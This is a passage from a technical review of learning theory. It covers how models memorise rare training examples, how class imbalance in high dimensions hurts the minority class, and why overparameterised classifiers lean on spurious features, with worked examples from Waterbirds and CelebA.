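An algorithm can fit an example without memorising it, if the other examples already determine the label. To separate the two, Feldman defines the label memorisation of an example as the difference between two probabilities:

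- the probability that the model predicts the example's label after training on the full dataset
- the same probability after training on the dataset without that example

If a network labels an unusual 3 correctly 95% of the time when that image is in its training set and 15% of the time when it is not, the memorisation value is 0.8. A typical 3 would have a value near zero, because thousands of similar images have the same label. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when the value exceeds some fixed level such as 0.5. Averaged over a dataset, memorisation equals the expected gap between test error and training error, apart from the negligible effect of removing one example. A model with a training error near zero and a test error of 30% must therefore have an average memorisation value of about 0.3. (Feldman and Zhang measured the values for individual images in *What Neural Networks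 Memorize and Why* (2020).)

Theorem 2.3 is about fitting, and it implies memorisation only when the algorithm cannot predict a singleton's label from the rest of the data. In the Zipf example with random binary labels, an algorithm trained without the singleton predicts its label correctly half the time, so fitting the label requires a memorisation value of 0.5. With ten labels, it requires 0.9. If the algorithm could predict the label from neighbouring subgroups, it could fit the singleton without memorising it. Even when a simple rule explains all the labels, the algorithm still has to memorise if finding that rule is computationally impractical.

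### Wrong labels and limits on memorisation

Some singletons are mislabeled, and an algorithm that fits every singleton will fit those too. Feldman's Theorem 2.4 shows that fitting them all can still be the best policy. Not fitting a singleton raises the expected error by τ₁ times the observed label's lead, which is the probability that it is correct minus the probability of the next most likely label. Suppose there are two equally likely labels and random errors flip the labels of 10% of the examples. A singleton's label is then correct with probability 0.9, its lead is 0.8, and not fitting it adds 0.8 × 0.47/n to the expected error in the Zipf example. An algorithm that fits every singleton will be wrong about a tenth of their subgroups, but it cannot identify which tenth.

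If one example in a subgroup of twenty has a wrong label, an algorithm can detect the error from the other nineteen, and fitting that label can do harm. So the best algorithm for noisy data memorises examples seen only once, without necessarily fitting the whole training set. As noise increases, the labels of these single examples are less likely to be correct, so memorising them helps less. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that at high noise rates memorising wrong patterns may make a model worse.

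Many training methods restrict memorisation, either as a side effect of keeping the model simple or on purpose, for example to protect the privacy of individual records. Feldman calls an algorithm γ-memorisation limited if no example's memorisation value can exceed γ. With ten equally likely labels and γ = 0.5, such an algorithm labels a singleton correctly with probability at most 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, so its error on the singletons' subgroups is at least 40%. The table gives the resulting error for three Zipf distributions.

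| Subgroups | Training examples | Lowest possible error | Future examples from subgroups seen once | Cost of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 3.7% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 8.8% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 7.8% | 3.1 points |

Feldman then combines these problems into one population. If five sixths of a dataset of 60,000 examples come from the first distribution and one sixth from the second, the same limit on memorisation raises the smaller group's error more than twice as much as the larger group's. If the first and third distributions are mixed in equal parts, the more varied group's error rises twice as much as the other's. Because a uniform limit affects groups unequally, Feldman suggests looser limits for the groups whose error rises more. For privacy, this means accepting a higher risk for those groups.

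### From single points to clusters

So far each subgroup has been a single point that can recur exactly, but photographs and sentences almost never do. One could therefore object that failing to fit a training example need not increase test error. If a trained image classifier's predictions were made wrong on its exact training images and left unchanged everywhere else, it would fit none of its training data, yet its test error would stay the same.

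Feldman answers that real algorithms don't behave like this doctored classifier. When they change their prediction for one image, they tend to change it for similar images too. Feldman formalises this as subpopulation coupling. An algorithm has coupling λ on singletons if the distribution of its predictions for a singleton differs by at most 1 − λ from the distribution for a random member of the same subgroup. With λ = 1, the two distributions are identical. The doctored classifier has coupling near zero wherever the original was accurate.

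Theorem 3.2 extends the earlier bound to clusters by multiplying each cost by the coupling. If a deterministic algorithm mislabels a singleton, it also mislabels at least a share λ of the singleton's subgroup, so the cost is at least λτ₁. For a randomised algorithm, the theorem as stated is slightly too strong, because the definition guarantees only that the subgroup error is at least the singleton error minus (1 − λ), which can be less than λ times the singleton error. The difference disappears as λ approaches 1.

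Fitting an example seen only once improves accuracy on future examples only to the extent that it is coupled with labelling the rest of the subgroup correctly. The coupling is clearest in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new example the label of the closest training example. If every subgroup is compact and far from the others, one example determines the label of the whole subgroup, and λ is 1. For neural networks, Feldman argues only by analogy that there is probably some coupling, because their last layers behave partly like nearest-neighbour rules and partly like linear classifiers.

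### When a linear classifier can learn from one example

Theorem 3.5 gives conditions under which a linear classifier has strong coupling. Any two examples from the same subgroup must point in fairly similar directions, with a cosine of at least c between them. Each example must also be nearly perpendicular to every combination of examples from other subgroups, with a cosine of at most c²/(8√n). The theorem covers any linear classifier whose margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example) is at least half the largest possible. Standard training by gradient descent can achieve such a margin.

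The proof writes the classifier's weights as a sum of training examples, w = a·x + v, where x is a singleton and v collects the contributions of all the others. Adding up one example from each subgroup, each multiplied by its label (±1), separates any labelling with a margin of at least c/(2√n). The classifier must give x a substantial coefficient a to come within half of that margin on x, because v is nearly orthogonal to x and contributes almost nothing to its score. On a new example from the same subgroup, v again contributes almost nothing, while a·x contributes at least c times a with the same sign as on x, so the new example gets the singleton's label.

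These conditions require very many features. If the subgroups' centres point in random directions in d dimensions, the cosine between an example and the nearest combination of n others is about √(n/d). Keeping this below a multiple of 1/√n requires d to be of order n². For 50,000 examples, that means at least 2.5 billion features, far more than ordinary image classifiers have in their internal representations. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so linear classifiers may manage with fewer features, though the theorem doesn't show that they do.

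Theorem 3.5 does not apply to the three-cluster mixture, where no linear rule could serve the rare subgroup at any dimension. The theorem requires near-right angles, but in that mixture the rare negatives' centre lies in exactly the same direction as the positives'. With enough features, a linear classifier can still memorise a singleton rare negative by using the random noise peculiar to that example. New rare negatives don't share that noise, so the fitted label does not carry over to them, and the classifier has almost no coupling unless it also misclassifies many positives.

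Whether a model is too simple for a rare subgroup depends on both the type of model and where the subgroup lies in feature space. A linear classifier has one weight per feature plus a threshold, so it can fit few labellings with two features but any labelling of a typical dataset with billions. The extra capacity helps a rare subgroup only if some direction in feature space distinguishes it from the rest of the data.

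### Memorising more than the label

Memorising a label takes very little space. But Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks an accurate model must also store most of the content of the examples it saw only once, including details irrelevant to the task. They measured how much someone who already knows the true distribution could still learn about the training set by inspecting the model. In their tasks, this amount is a constant fraction of all the information in the training data.

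In the first task studied by Brown and colleagues, each subgroup has a hidden string of d random bits. A training example is the beginning of that string, cut off at a random point, with some of its bits replaced at random. Its label is the next bit. A test example from the same subgroup will usually stop at a different point. That point can't be predicted, so the algorithm has to keep all the bits it has seen, including the corrupted ones. Brown and colleagues proved that as a model's error approaches the optimum, the model must contain nearly all the information in its singletons.

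The second task is closer to image labelling. Each cluster fixes a few bits and leaves the rest random, and the algorithm has to identify the cluster that produced a new example. In one setting that Brown and colleagues study, with 1,000 singletons of 10,000 bits each, only about 350 bits per cluster are fixed. A single example does not reveal which bits are fixed, so the model has to store much of the random remainder too. Their proof technique cannot show that the model must store more than about 72% of the bits, but they conjecture that the true figure approaches 100%.

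Like Feldman's theorem, these results apply to useless singletons as well as useful ones. In a distribution like the two-frequency example, a near-optimal model has to store the details of examples whose subgroups will practically never recur. The proofs assume that the subgroups are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language or images. They expect weaker versions to hold without this assumption, as long as each example mixes useful and irrelevant information that the algorithm can't distinguish.

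### How later work has narrowed the claim

An algorithm needs to memorise less when a subgroup has more than one example. In Brown and colleagues' second task, an algorithm with about log d examples of a cluster can identify the fixed bits, because the others vary, and then needs to store only a few bits. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, measured how quickly this need falls and extended the theory from strings of bits to Gaussian clusters, which are closer to the numerical representations inside neural networks.

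Their basic task is to tell whether a point comes from a given cluster or from a fixed background distribution, after seeing k examples of the cluster. An accurate algorithm must retain at least about d/k bits of information about those examples, beyond what it has learned about the cluster. Simple algorithms come close to this minimum for k up to about √d. In the task from Brown and colleagues, the minimum falls much faster, as d/4^k. Going from one example to five cuts the minimum by a factor of 5 for Gaussian clusters and by a factor of 256 for clusters with fixed bits. In a mixture of many clusters, those with the fewest examples add the most to the total. More data is the only way to reduce memorisation in these tasks without losing accuracy.

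None of this contradicts the original theorem, but it means that memorisation can be more or less necessary. The theorem also assumes that an example's appearance reveals nothing about how common its subgroup is, which may not be true of real data. An algorithm that could recognise a corrupted scan as a one-off could ignore it without losing accuracy. Similarly, a model that has already learned from other data may predict a singleton's label correctly without having seen it, and then has no need to memorise it. According to the 2025 survey, it is unclear whether the theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

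Fitting every singleton does not guarantee a good classifier. Bolatov and colleagues point out that Feldman's work sets no upper bound on the error for natural data. *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (2024) proves that some networks that fit their whole training set do badly on new examples, however much data they are trained on. The networks that may fail include those with close to the fewest parameters that can fit the data, roughly the square root of the number of examples.

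Other work suggests the theorem may understate the benefit of memorising. In Feldman's model, a memorised example helps only with its own subgroup. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features that appeared only separately in its training data.

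## Theory: why the smaller class loses more in high dimensions

When a linear classifier fits its training labels partly by memorising noise, its accuracy drops on new examples, usually most for the smaller class. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) calculates this drop exactly for two Gaussian classes. The rare group in that paper is a labelled minority class rather than a hidden subgroup.

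### The setting

There are n training examples, each with d features. A share π of the examples belongs to the minority class and forms a Gaussian cluster around a point μ. The rest form a cluster around −μ. Both clusters have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

Here n and d grow together with the ratio n/d fixed, so some estimation error always remains, whereas in classical statistics d stays fixed and every estimate becomes exact as n grows. *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) used this limit for a single Gaussian cloud whose labels depend on a weighted sum of the features. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) used it for imbalanced mixtures.

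If n/d is below a threshold, some linear rule almost certainly fits every training label. Of the rules that do, the max-margin classifier is the one with the widest margin. It also matters for logistic regression, because gradient descent on the ordinary logistic loss gradually approaches the same boundary when the data are separable.

The classifier scores each example x with the logit β·x + β₀ and predicts "minority" when the logit is positive. The vector β has length 1 and sets the direction of the boundary. The offset β₀ shifts the boundary towards one class or the other.

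### Training scores and test scores

On new examples, each class's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves are centred at ρ‖μ‖ + β₀ for the minority and −ρ‖μ‖ + β₀ for the majority, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between β and μ. With a perfect direction, ρ would be 1. Noise in the training data tilts β away from μ, so ρ is smaller and the two curves overlap more. The errors approach

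- minority error = Φ(−ρ‖μ‖ − β₀)
- majority error = Φ(−ρ‖μ‖ + β₀)

Ordinary training makes β₀ negative, which raises the minority's error and lowers the majority's. For example, if ρ‖μ‖ = 1.2 and β₀ = −1, the minority error is Φ(−0.2), or 42%, and the majority error is Φ(−2.2), or 1.4%. If β₀ were 0, both would be Φ(−1.2), or 11.5%.

The training scores follow the same bell curves, except that every score that would have fallen short of the margin κ sits exactly at the margin. A histogram of training scores therefore shows two cleanly separated classes, even when the test scores overlap heavily.

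Lyu and colleagues showed that when the classifier moves scores in this way, the squared distance moved, averaged over all training examples, must equal (1 − ρ²)d/n. This limit is higher when there are more features per example, which allows a wider margin on the training data. The limit applies to both classes together, and moving an example a given distance uses up the same amount of it in either class. Shifting the boundary towards the minority lets each of the many majority examples move a little less but requires each of the few minority examples to move further. The margin is widest when the total distance moved is the same for both classes. If the minority makes up 15% of the data, its average example must therefore move 85/15, or about 5.7, times as far as the average majority example.

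Lyu and colleagues simulated this case with 10,000 training examples, 4,000 features and ‖μ‖ = 1.75. The training scores matched the truncated curves, with more than half of the minority's curve raised to the margin. With these values, the formulas put 61% of the minority's training examples and 18% of the majority's at the margin. The minority takes up about 60% of the budget and has a test error of 25%, compared with 3% for the majority.

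When no linear rule fits all the training labels, logistic regression raises low scores more smoothly, without a sharp pile-up. This effect fades as the number of examples per feature grows.

### Moving the boundary back

Margin rebalancing requires a wider margin for the minority than for the majority, by a chosen ratio τ (unrelated to τ₁ in Feldman's theorem). Lyu and colleagues proved that τ changes only the offset, never the direction. The max-margin direction is the one with the widest gap between the two classes' nearest training examples, and τ merely determines where in that gap the boundary goes. If ordinary training gives an offset β₀ and a margin κ, rebalancing changes the offset to

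β₀ + κ(τ − 1)/(τ + 1).

A developer could get the same classifier by training normally and then moving the threshold. The τ that minimises balanced error makes the offset zero, so both classes have an error of Φ(−ρ‖μ‖). Kini and colleagues had already proved that the best ratio equalises the two errors. They also proved that on separable data, scaling the minority's loss or adding a constant to its score inside the loss does not change the boundary that training eventually approaches.

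According to Lyu and colleagues, the best τ is roughly √(1/π), up to a constant factor and except in extreme cases. The table shows the results of their exact formulas for the simulated setting (2.5 training examples per feature and ‖μ‖ = 1.75) at several minority shares.

| Minority share | Minority error | Majority error | Error of each class without the offset | Best τ | √(1/π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
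| 50% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 1 | 1.4 |
| 15% | 25% | 3.1% | 10.3% | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 54% | 0.8% | 12.4% | about 20 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 99% | under 0.01% | 21.5% | none | 10 |

The square-root rule is a poor guide to the actual value here. At a 5% share, it would leave a minority error of 22% and a majority error of 6%. At 1%, no positive τ is large enough to equalise the errors, because rebalancing can't move the boundary beyond the majority's nearest training examples. Equalising them would require moving the threshold further and misclassifying some majority training examples.

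Rebalancing also doesn't correct the tilt in the direction. At a minority share of 15%, a classifier using the true μ could have an error of 4.0% on both classes. The tilt raises this to 10.3%, and the offset then raises the minority's error to 25%. So about six percentage points of the minority's error come from having too little data to estimate the direction accurately, and about 15 come from the boundary's offset.

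Most of those 15 points cannot be removed without raising the average error. For the direction learned here, the offset with the lowest average error is −0.69, and the max-margin classifier's offset is −0.60. Setting the offset to zero raises the average error from 6.4% to 10.3%. With more features per example, the max-margin offset can be further from zero than the one that minimizes average error. For example, with twice as many features as examples, ‖μ‖ = 2 and a minority share of 10%, the max-margin offset is −1.55, while the one with the lowest average error is −0.94. Changing the offset from −1.55 to −0.94 lowers the minority error from 64% to 41% and the average error from 6.7% to 5.6%. Kini and colleagues likewise found that some rebalancing could reduce ordinary error as well as balanced error.

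Equal error rates don't guarantee reliable probabilities. When Lyu and colleagues chose the best τ and then converted the scores into probabilities, the probabilities were less accurate at smaller minority shares.

### When rebalancing is unnecessary, necessary or useless

A second theorem by Lyu and colleagues covers severe imbalance. It assumes that the minority share shrinks as the number of features grows, while the distance between the classes and the number of examples per feature both increase. The features need not be Gaussian, as long as they are independent and extreme values are rare.

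The theorem sets π proportional to d^(−a), ‖μ‖² to d^b and n to d^(1+c), with a − c below 1 so that the number of minority examples still grows. These exponents are easier to interpret through r, the number of features per minority example, which is d/(πn) and so grows like d^(a−c). There are three regimes:

- **High signal** (a − c < b, so r is far below ‖μ‖²): both errors approach zero without rebalancing.
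- **Moderate signal** (b < a − c < 2b, so r is between ‖μ‖² and ‖μ‖⁴): both errors approach zero if τ is far above r/‖μ‖² and far below √r. Without rebalancing, the minority error approaches 100%.
- **Low signal** (a − c > 2b, so r is far above ‖μ‖⁴): the balanced error is no better than the 50% of random guessing, whatever τ is.

A rough calculation explains why the behaviour changes when r is of order ‖μ‖² and again at ‖μ‖⁴. When minority examples are scarce, β points approximately along the difference between the two class averages. The minority's average contains noise of length about √r, which dominates β when r is large. The centre of each class then scores only about 2‖μ‖²/√r away from the midpoint between them. But each minority training example contributed its own noise to β, so it scores about √r higher than a new minority example would. Training uses these inflated scores and so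 places the decision boundary about √r/2 too far towards the minority. New minority examples mostly fall on the wrong side once √r/2 exceeds 2‖μ‖²/√r, which happens when r is larger than a multiple of ‖μ‖². Rebalancing can correct this until r is much larger than ‖μ‖⁴, when the class centres are too close together along β for any threshold to separate the classes.

Lyu and colleagues simulated the case b = 0.3 and c = 0.1 with 2,000 features, which gives about 4,300 training examples and ‖μ‖ of about 2.7. The boundaries are at a = 0.4 and a = 0.7, so rebalancing is necessary below a minority share of about 5%, or 205 examples, and nothing works below about 0.5%, or 21 examples. Both thresholds are approximate because the theorem leaves out constant factors.

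With 2,000 features, the changes between regimes are also gradual. At the 5% boundary, the formulas for fixed n/d give a minority error of about 19% without rebalancing and 2% for both classes without the offset. At the 0.5% boundary, ordinary training misclassifies nearly the whole minority, but an ideally placed threshold would give an error of about 10% on each class. "Nothing works" is therefore true only in the limit. The shortage of minority examples still raises the error substantially, because a classifier that knew μ would have an error of only 0.3%.

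### When features vastly outnumber examples

Mor and Carmon (2025), in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*, keep the number of training examples fixed and let the number of features, d, grow without limit. Their model allows any number of classes, with centres at right angles to one another. Each feature has variance 1/d, and the squared length of class i's centre is s_i/√d, where s_i is the strength of that class's signal. This scaling keeps the problem from becoming trivial or impossible as d grows.

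With so many features, nearly every training example ends up at the margin. If the classifier has no offset, every example also has nearly the same influence. For two classes, the direction is then the sum of the minority's training examples minus the sum of the majority's. Because these are sums rather than averages, the larger class contributes more noise. When a new example from class y arrives, the signal in its score is proportional to s_y N_y, where N_y is the number of training examples from its class. The noise is proportional to √(N_y + N_k), where N_k is the number from the other class. The error on class y is therefore

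Φ(−s_y N_y/√(N_y + N_k)).

Adding majority examples leaves the minority's signal unchanged but increases the noise, so the minority's error approaches 50%. Mor and Carmon correct this by giving each class a margin inversely proportional to s_i N_i. When both signals have strength s, this turns the sums into averages and both errors become Φ(−s/√(1/N_y + 1/N_k)), which extra majority examples reduce. The table shows the effect for ten minority examples and s = 1.

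| Majority examples | Minority error, equal margins | Error of each class, adjusted margins |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 17% | 0.13% |
| 1,000 | 38% | 0.08% |

The ten minority examples contain enough information for an error below 0.1%, but ordinary training uses it poorly. If the classifier also learns an offset and the classes differ in size, the worst class's error under ordinary training approaches 100%, because the offset favours the larger class and its effect outgrows the signal as features are added. Adjusting the margins prevents this, as does subtracting a suitable constant from each class's score after training. Mor and Carmon proved that, with equal signals, the best such constants do at least as well as the best margins. With unequal signals, either correction can perform better.

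Both theories predict this failure. In units where each feature has a variance of 1, ‖μ‖⁴ in Mor and Carmon's model is s²d, and the number of features per minority example is d/N, where N is the number of minority examples. The ratio of the first to the second is s²N, which stays fixed as d grows. The model is therefore on the border between the moderate-signal and low-signal regimes of Lyu and colleagues, where an unadjusted offset ruins accuracy on the minority and the best achievable error settles between zero and 50%.

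No single function of the class sizes gives the best margin ratio at every number of features. When the classifier learns an offset, Mor and Carmon make each margin inversely proportional to the class's size, which gives a ratio of 9 for a minority share π of 10%. The square-root rule gives 3.2, but it describes data in which many majority examples lie well clear of the margin. As the number of features per example grows, the exact formula of Lyu and colleagues also tends to (1 − π)/π, or 9.

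### Checks on real data

Lyu and colleagues looked for the truncated score distribution in three datasets, each cut down to two imbalanced classes:

- **Cells:** 953 T cells of two types, described by the activity of 2,000 genes, with a minority share of 20%.
- **Images:** 555 photographs of dogs and deer, described by 512 features from a trained image network, with deer as the 10% minority.
- **Text:** 6,377 film reviews, described by 768 features from the language model BERT, with negative reviews as the 2% minority.

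In all three, truncated bell curves fitted the training scores and the minority had the lower test accuracy. This supports the description of overfitting, but the researchers judged the fit from plots, and other features of the data could also make a class harder to classify. Because they trained only a linear classifier on fixed features, the test is close to the theory's setting.

*Universality of max-margin classifiers* (2023) proves that for certain non-Gaussian features in high dimensions, a max-margin classifier's error depends only on how the features vary together and with the label. This is one explanation for why Gaussian formulas can work on data that aren't Gaussian. The proof covers independent features and features produced by a random transformation, but not the features of a trained network.

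Mor and Carmon found that their formulas closely matched simulations with 100,000 features. They then tested a nonlinear kernel classifier, which compares each new example with the training examples, on photographs encoded by the image model CLIP, with 500 examples in the largest class and five in the smallest. Ordinary training did badly on the worst class, especially with a learned offset, and the margins and constants suggested by the theory were close to the best ones. When they retrained CLIP itself, the results only partly agreed with the theory. A loss function that can fail badly under the theory did about as well as adjusted margins. They suggest that this happened because the network had not trained long enough to approach the theory's limit and because its features changed during training.

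### What the models leave out

In both models, each class is a single cluster with no rare subgroups. Rebalancing uses class labels and moves the boundary for a whole class at once. If a rare subgroup of the majority class lies near the boundary, moving the boundary to help the minority class will raise the subgroup's error. Kini and colleagues analysed mixtures with two groups in each class, but their method requires a group label for each training example.

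The main results also assume that both classes are spread by the same amount in every direction. If the minority's scores were more widely spread than the majority's, a boundary halfway between the centres would still misclassify more of the minority, so a zero offset would no longer equalise the errors. Lyu and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, results for clusters that are stretched in some directions and for more than two classes. Both theories also assume fixed features, so neither describes how imbalance affects the features that a network trained from scratch learns from the same data.

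## Theory: when fitting rare examples helps and when it misleads

In Feldman's theorem, fitting rare examples lowers an algorithm's error. In the high-dimensional models of class imbalance, however, noise memorised from training examples never makes a new example easier to classify. These results are compatible because a large model can fit a rare example using a feature that the rest of the subgroup shares, or using noise peculiar to that example.

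### Core, spurious and noise features

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied training data in which some attribute tends to accompany the label and can serve as a shortcut for predicting it. Core features depend on the label, spurious features depend on that attribute, and noise features vary from example to example independently of both. In a bird photograph, the bird is the core feature and the background may be a spurious one. Two labels and two backgrounds give two majority groups, where the background matches the label, and two minority groups, where it doesn't.

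Their main example is Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of one photograph collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forests, and the water backgrounds are oceans or natural lakes. The training set has 4,795 images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

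*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives these counts but assigns them to the wrong groups in its text. In each class, 5% of the birds appear on the background typical of the other class, so both minority groups are rare subgroups. Waterbirds are also a minority class, so the 56 waterbirds on land belong to a rare class and are rare within it.

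### Why the smallest-norm rule memorises the minority

The theory uses a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features. The core feature has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of about 1. The spurious feature has a mean of +1 or −1, depending on the background, and very little noise. When there are far more noise features than examples, training approaches the max-margin rule. This is also the smallest-norm rule, meaning it has the smallest sum of squared weights among rules that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

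The noise vectors of different examples are nearly at right angles, so adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights raises that example's score and leaves the others almost unchanged. Memorising an example in this way adds δ²/q to the sum of squared weights, where δ is the increase in its score and q is the squared length of its noise vector.

Suppose the minority makes up 5% of each class, as in Waterbirds, the core feature has a standard deviation of exactly 1, and the spurious feature has no noise. A classifier could fit the training set in two simple ways:

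- With the spurious feature alone, a weight of 1 gives every majority example a score of 1 and every minority example a score of −1. Each minority example then needs 2 more points from its noise vector, at a cost of 4/q. Averaged over all examples, this is 0.20/q.
- With the core feature alone, the groups are equally easy, but the feature is so noisy that most examples in every group fall short of a score of 1. Even with the best weight, the average cost is about 0.46/q.

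The shortcut has a smaller squared norm because it requires the classifier to memorise only the minority. With many examples, the weights on the two features add a negligible amount to this norm. The smallest-norm rule uses both features, with 1.8 times as much weight on the spurious feature as on the core feature, and has a squared norm of about 0.14/q. It fits every minority example in training. But a new minority example has different noise, so its score depends only on the core and spurious features, and the rule gets 79% of such examples wrong.

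The table repeats this calculation for other minority shares and compares the large model with a small one that has unlimited data and no noise features.

| Minority share of each class | Large model, minority error | Large model, majority error | Small model, minority error | Small model, minority error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 20% | 39% | 4.3% | 38% | 16% |
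| 10% | 58% | 1.4% | 54% | 16% |
| 5% | 79% | 0.3% | 68% | 16% |
| 1% | over 99.9% | about 0% | 90% | 16% |

Without reweighting, the small model fails because of its training objective, and its minority error follows the formula for two Gaussian classes with Δ = 2. Reweighting the groups equally makes each background as common with one label as with the other, so the background no longer helps predict the label. The large model does slightly worse than the small one under ordinary training. Reweighting doesn't help it, because weights in the loss don't change the max-margin rule.

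Theorem 1 of Sagawa and colleagues proves the contrast in an extreme case. It assumes at least 2,000 majority examples for every minority example, at least 100 minority examples and an almost noiseless spurious feature. With enough noise features, the worst-group error of the max-margin rule is then at least two thirds. With no noise features and unlimited data, a reweighted classifier has a worst-group error below one quarter. Large models also failed under milder imbalance. In a simulation with a 10% minority and 3,000 examples, the worst-group error of very large models levelled off at about 55%, close to the 58% in the table. The largest models did best on the worst group when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the groups equal in size.

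### Why undersampling beat upweighting

Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in images. On Waterbirds, they trained reweighted linear classifiers on random combinations of features from a fixed image network. The lowest worst-group error, 26.6%, came from a model that used 90 combinations and did not fit all its training labels. Models large enough to fit them all had worst-group errors of at least 42.4%. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which blond men are the smallest group. On this dataset, the worst-group error of a reweighted neural network rose from 25.6% at the smallest size to more than 60% at sizes that fit every training label.

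Undersampling works where upweighting fails because it removes the majority examples that made the core feature expensive to use. With groups of equal size, the shortcut has no advantage. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest and trained a large network on the remaining 3.4% of the data. Its worst-group error was 15.1% and its average error 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the best reweighted model. Strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a model from fitting every training label, also made reweighting more effective, but at some cost in average error. (There is a separate minimax argument for undersampling, which concerns the best any method can do with few minority examples.)

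### What later work changed

Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models had higher worst-group error only under reweighting. Without it, worst-group error was high at every model size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, trained a wider range of networks without reweighting and found that increasing model size either left worst-group error unchanged or reduced it. On Waterbirds, replacing a pretrained 18-layer network with a 152-layer one lowered worst-group error by about 18%.

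LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned pretrained networks and balanced the classes instead of the groups, because group labels are often unavailable. Larger models generally did better on the worst group, but only with a suitable balancing method. Undersampling could lower worst-group accuracy, as it did on Waterbirds. Equalising the two classes there means discarding about 70% of the landbirds, which cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

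A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds and measured a worst-group accuracy of 74%, which rose to 94% when they showed it birds on a plain grey background. A network trained with no minority examples scored 38% on the normal images and also 94% on the grey ones. Retraining only the last layer on a small set with balanced groups greatly improved worst-group accuracy. These networks started from weights pretrained on a large image collection, which may have already taught them much about birds. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the same method to medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that the model remained susceptible to spurious features. The smallest-norm argument may therefore better describe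 how a last layer weighs its inputs than which features a deep network learns.

The original model assumes that the shortcut is less noisy than the core feature, which Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge need not be true. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) reproduced the failure with a core feature that fully predicts the label but is smaller in scale, so the classifier learns it more slowly. The shortcut matched the label in 90% of their training examples. Without noise features, the classifier first relied on the shortcut, then had to learn the core feature to fit the minority, and ended up accurate on both groups. With noise features, it memorised the minority examples instead. The training loss reached zero before the classifier had learned the core feature, so learning stopped.

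Studies of deep networks provide some evidence of this. Bayat and colleagues estimated label memorisation in Waterbirds and found that it was higher in the minority groups than in the majority groups. In experiments reported in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), disrupting a small share of a network's neurons substantially lowered its accuracy on minority examples but had little effect on the majority.

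### Two groups with different labelling rules

In Waterbirds, classifying by the bird is the right rule for every group. *Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2022) analyses a case in which each group may need its own rule, as when a drug works under different conditions in men and women. In its Teacher-Mixture model, the inputs form two overlapping Gaussian clusters, one per group. Each group has its own linear rule, called a teacher, that labels its inputs, so both labels occur in both groups. A single linear classifier then learns from the combined data.

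They calculate each group's accuracy in the same high-dimensional limit as Lyu and colleagues, using the replica method from statistical physics. The method does not give a rigorous proof here, but simulations agree with its results. They measure unfairness by the ratio of the two groups' accuracies and treat a ratio below 80% as a serious disparity.

Suppose the two groups' rules differ, but both clusters have the same centre and both rules pass through it. A linear classifier's error on a group is then the angle between its own rule and the group's rule, divided by 180°. If the cosine between the two groups' rules is 0.8, they are 37° apart, so the two error rates must add up to at least 20.5% for any linear classifier. The rule with the lowest average error is the larger group's rule, which gives the larger group no error and the smaller group 20.5%, even if the split is 51 to 49. As in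 the university admissions example, the error arises because the model has limited capacity, and it falls on the smaller group because the objective is to minimize average error.

Accuracy can also differ between groups when the same rule determines the labels in both. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found large disparities when the groups differed in size and group membership was correlated with the label, even though one linear classifier could have labelled both groups perfectly. The disparities were larger when there were fewer examples per feature, which suggests that sample size is the cause.

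Even when each group supplies half of the data, the classifier is less accurate on the more spread-out cluster. A compact group needs fewer examples, and in some settings it had the higher accuracy with only 10% of the data. One reason is that nearly all members of a compact cluster have the same label when the cluster lies to one side of its labelling boundary. Collecting data until the groups are the same size may therefore leave the more varied group with lower accuracy. For the drug example, the researchers conclude that a trial would need more women than men if women's responses vary more.

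In the Teacher-Mixture model, training a separate classifier for each group usually harms the smaller one. When the minority made up 10% of the data and the groups' rules were similar enough, joint training gave the minority higher accuracy than training on its own data, unless the whole dataset was very small. The larger group also gained from joint training at intermediate dataset sizes. As a compromise, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues propose training one network per group with a penalty that pulls the networks' weights together. In the Teacher-Mixture model, this narrowed the accuracy gap without harming the larger group, and a preliminary test on CelebA gave similar results. The method needs a group label for each training example, either known or estimated by a clustering algorithm.

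### When memorised noise reveals the class

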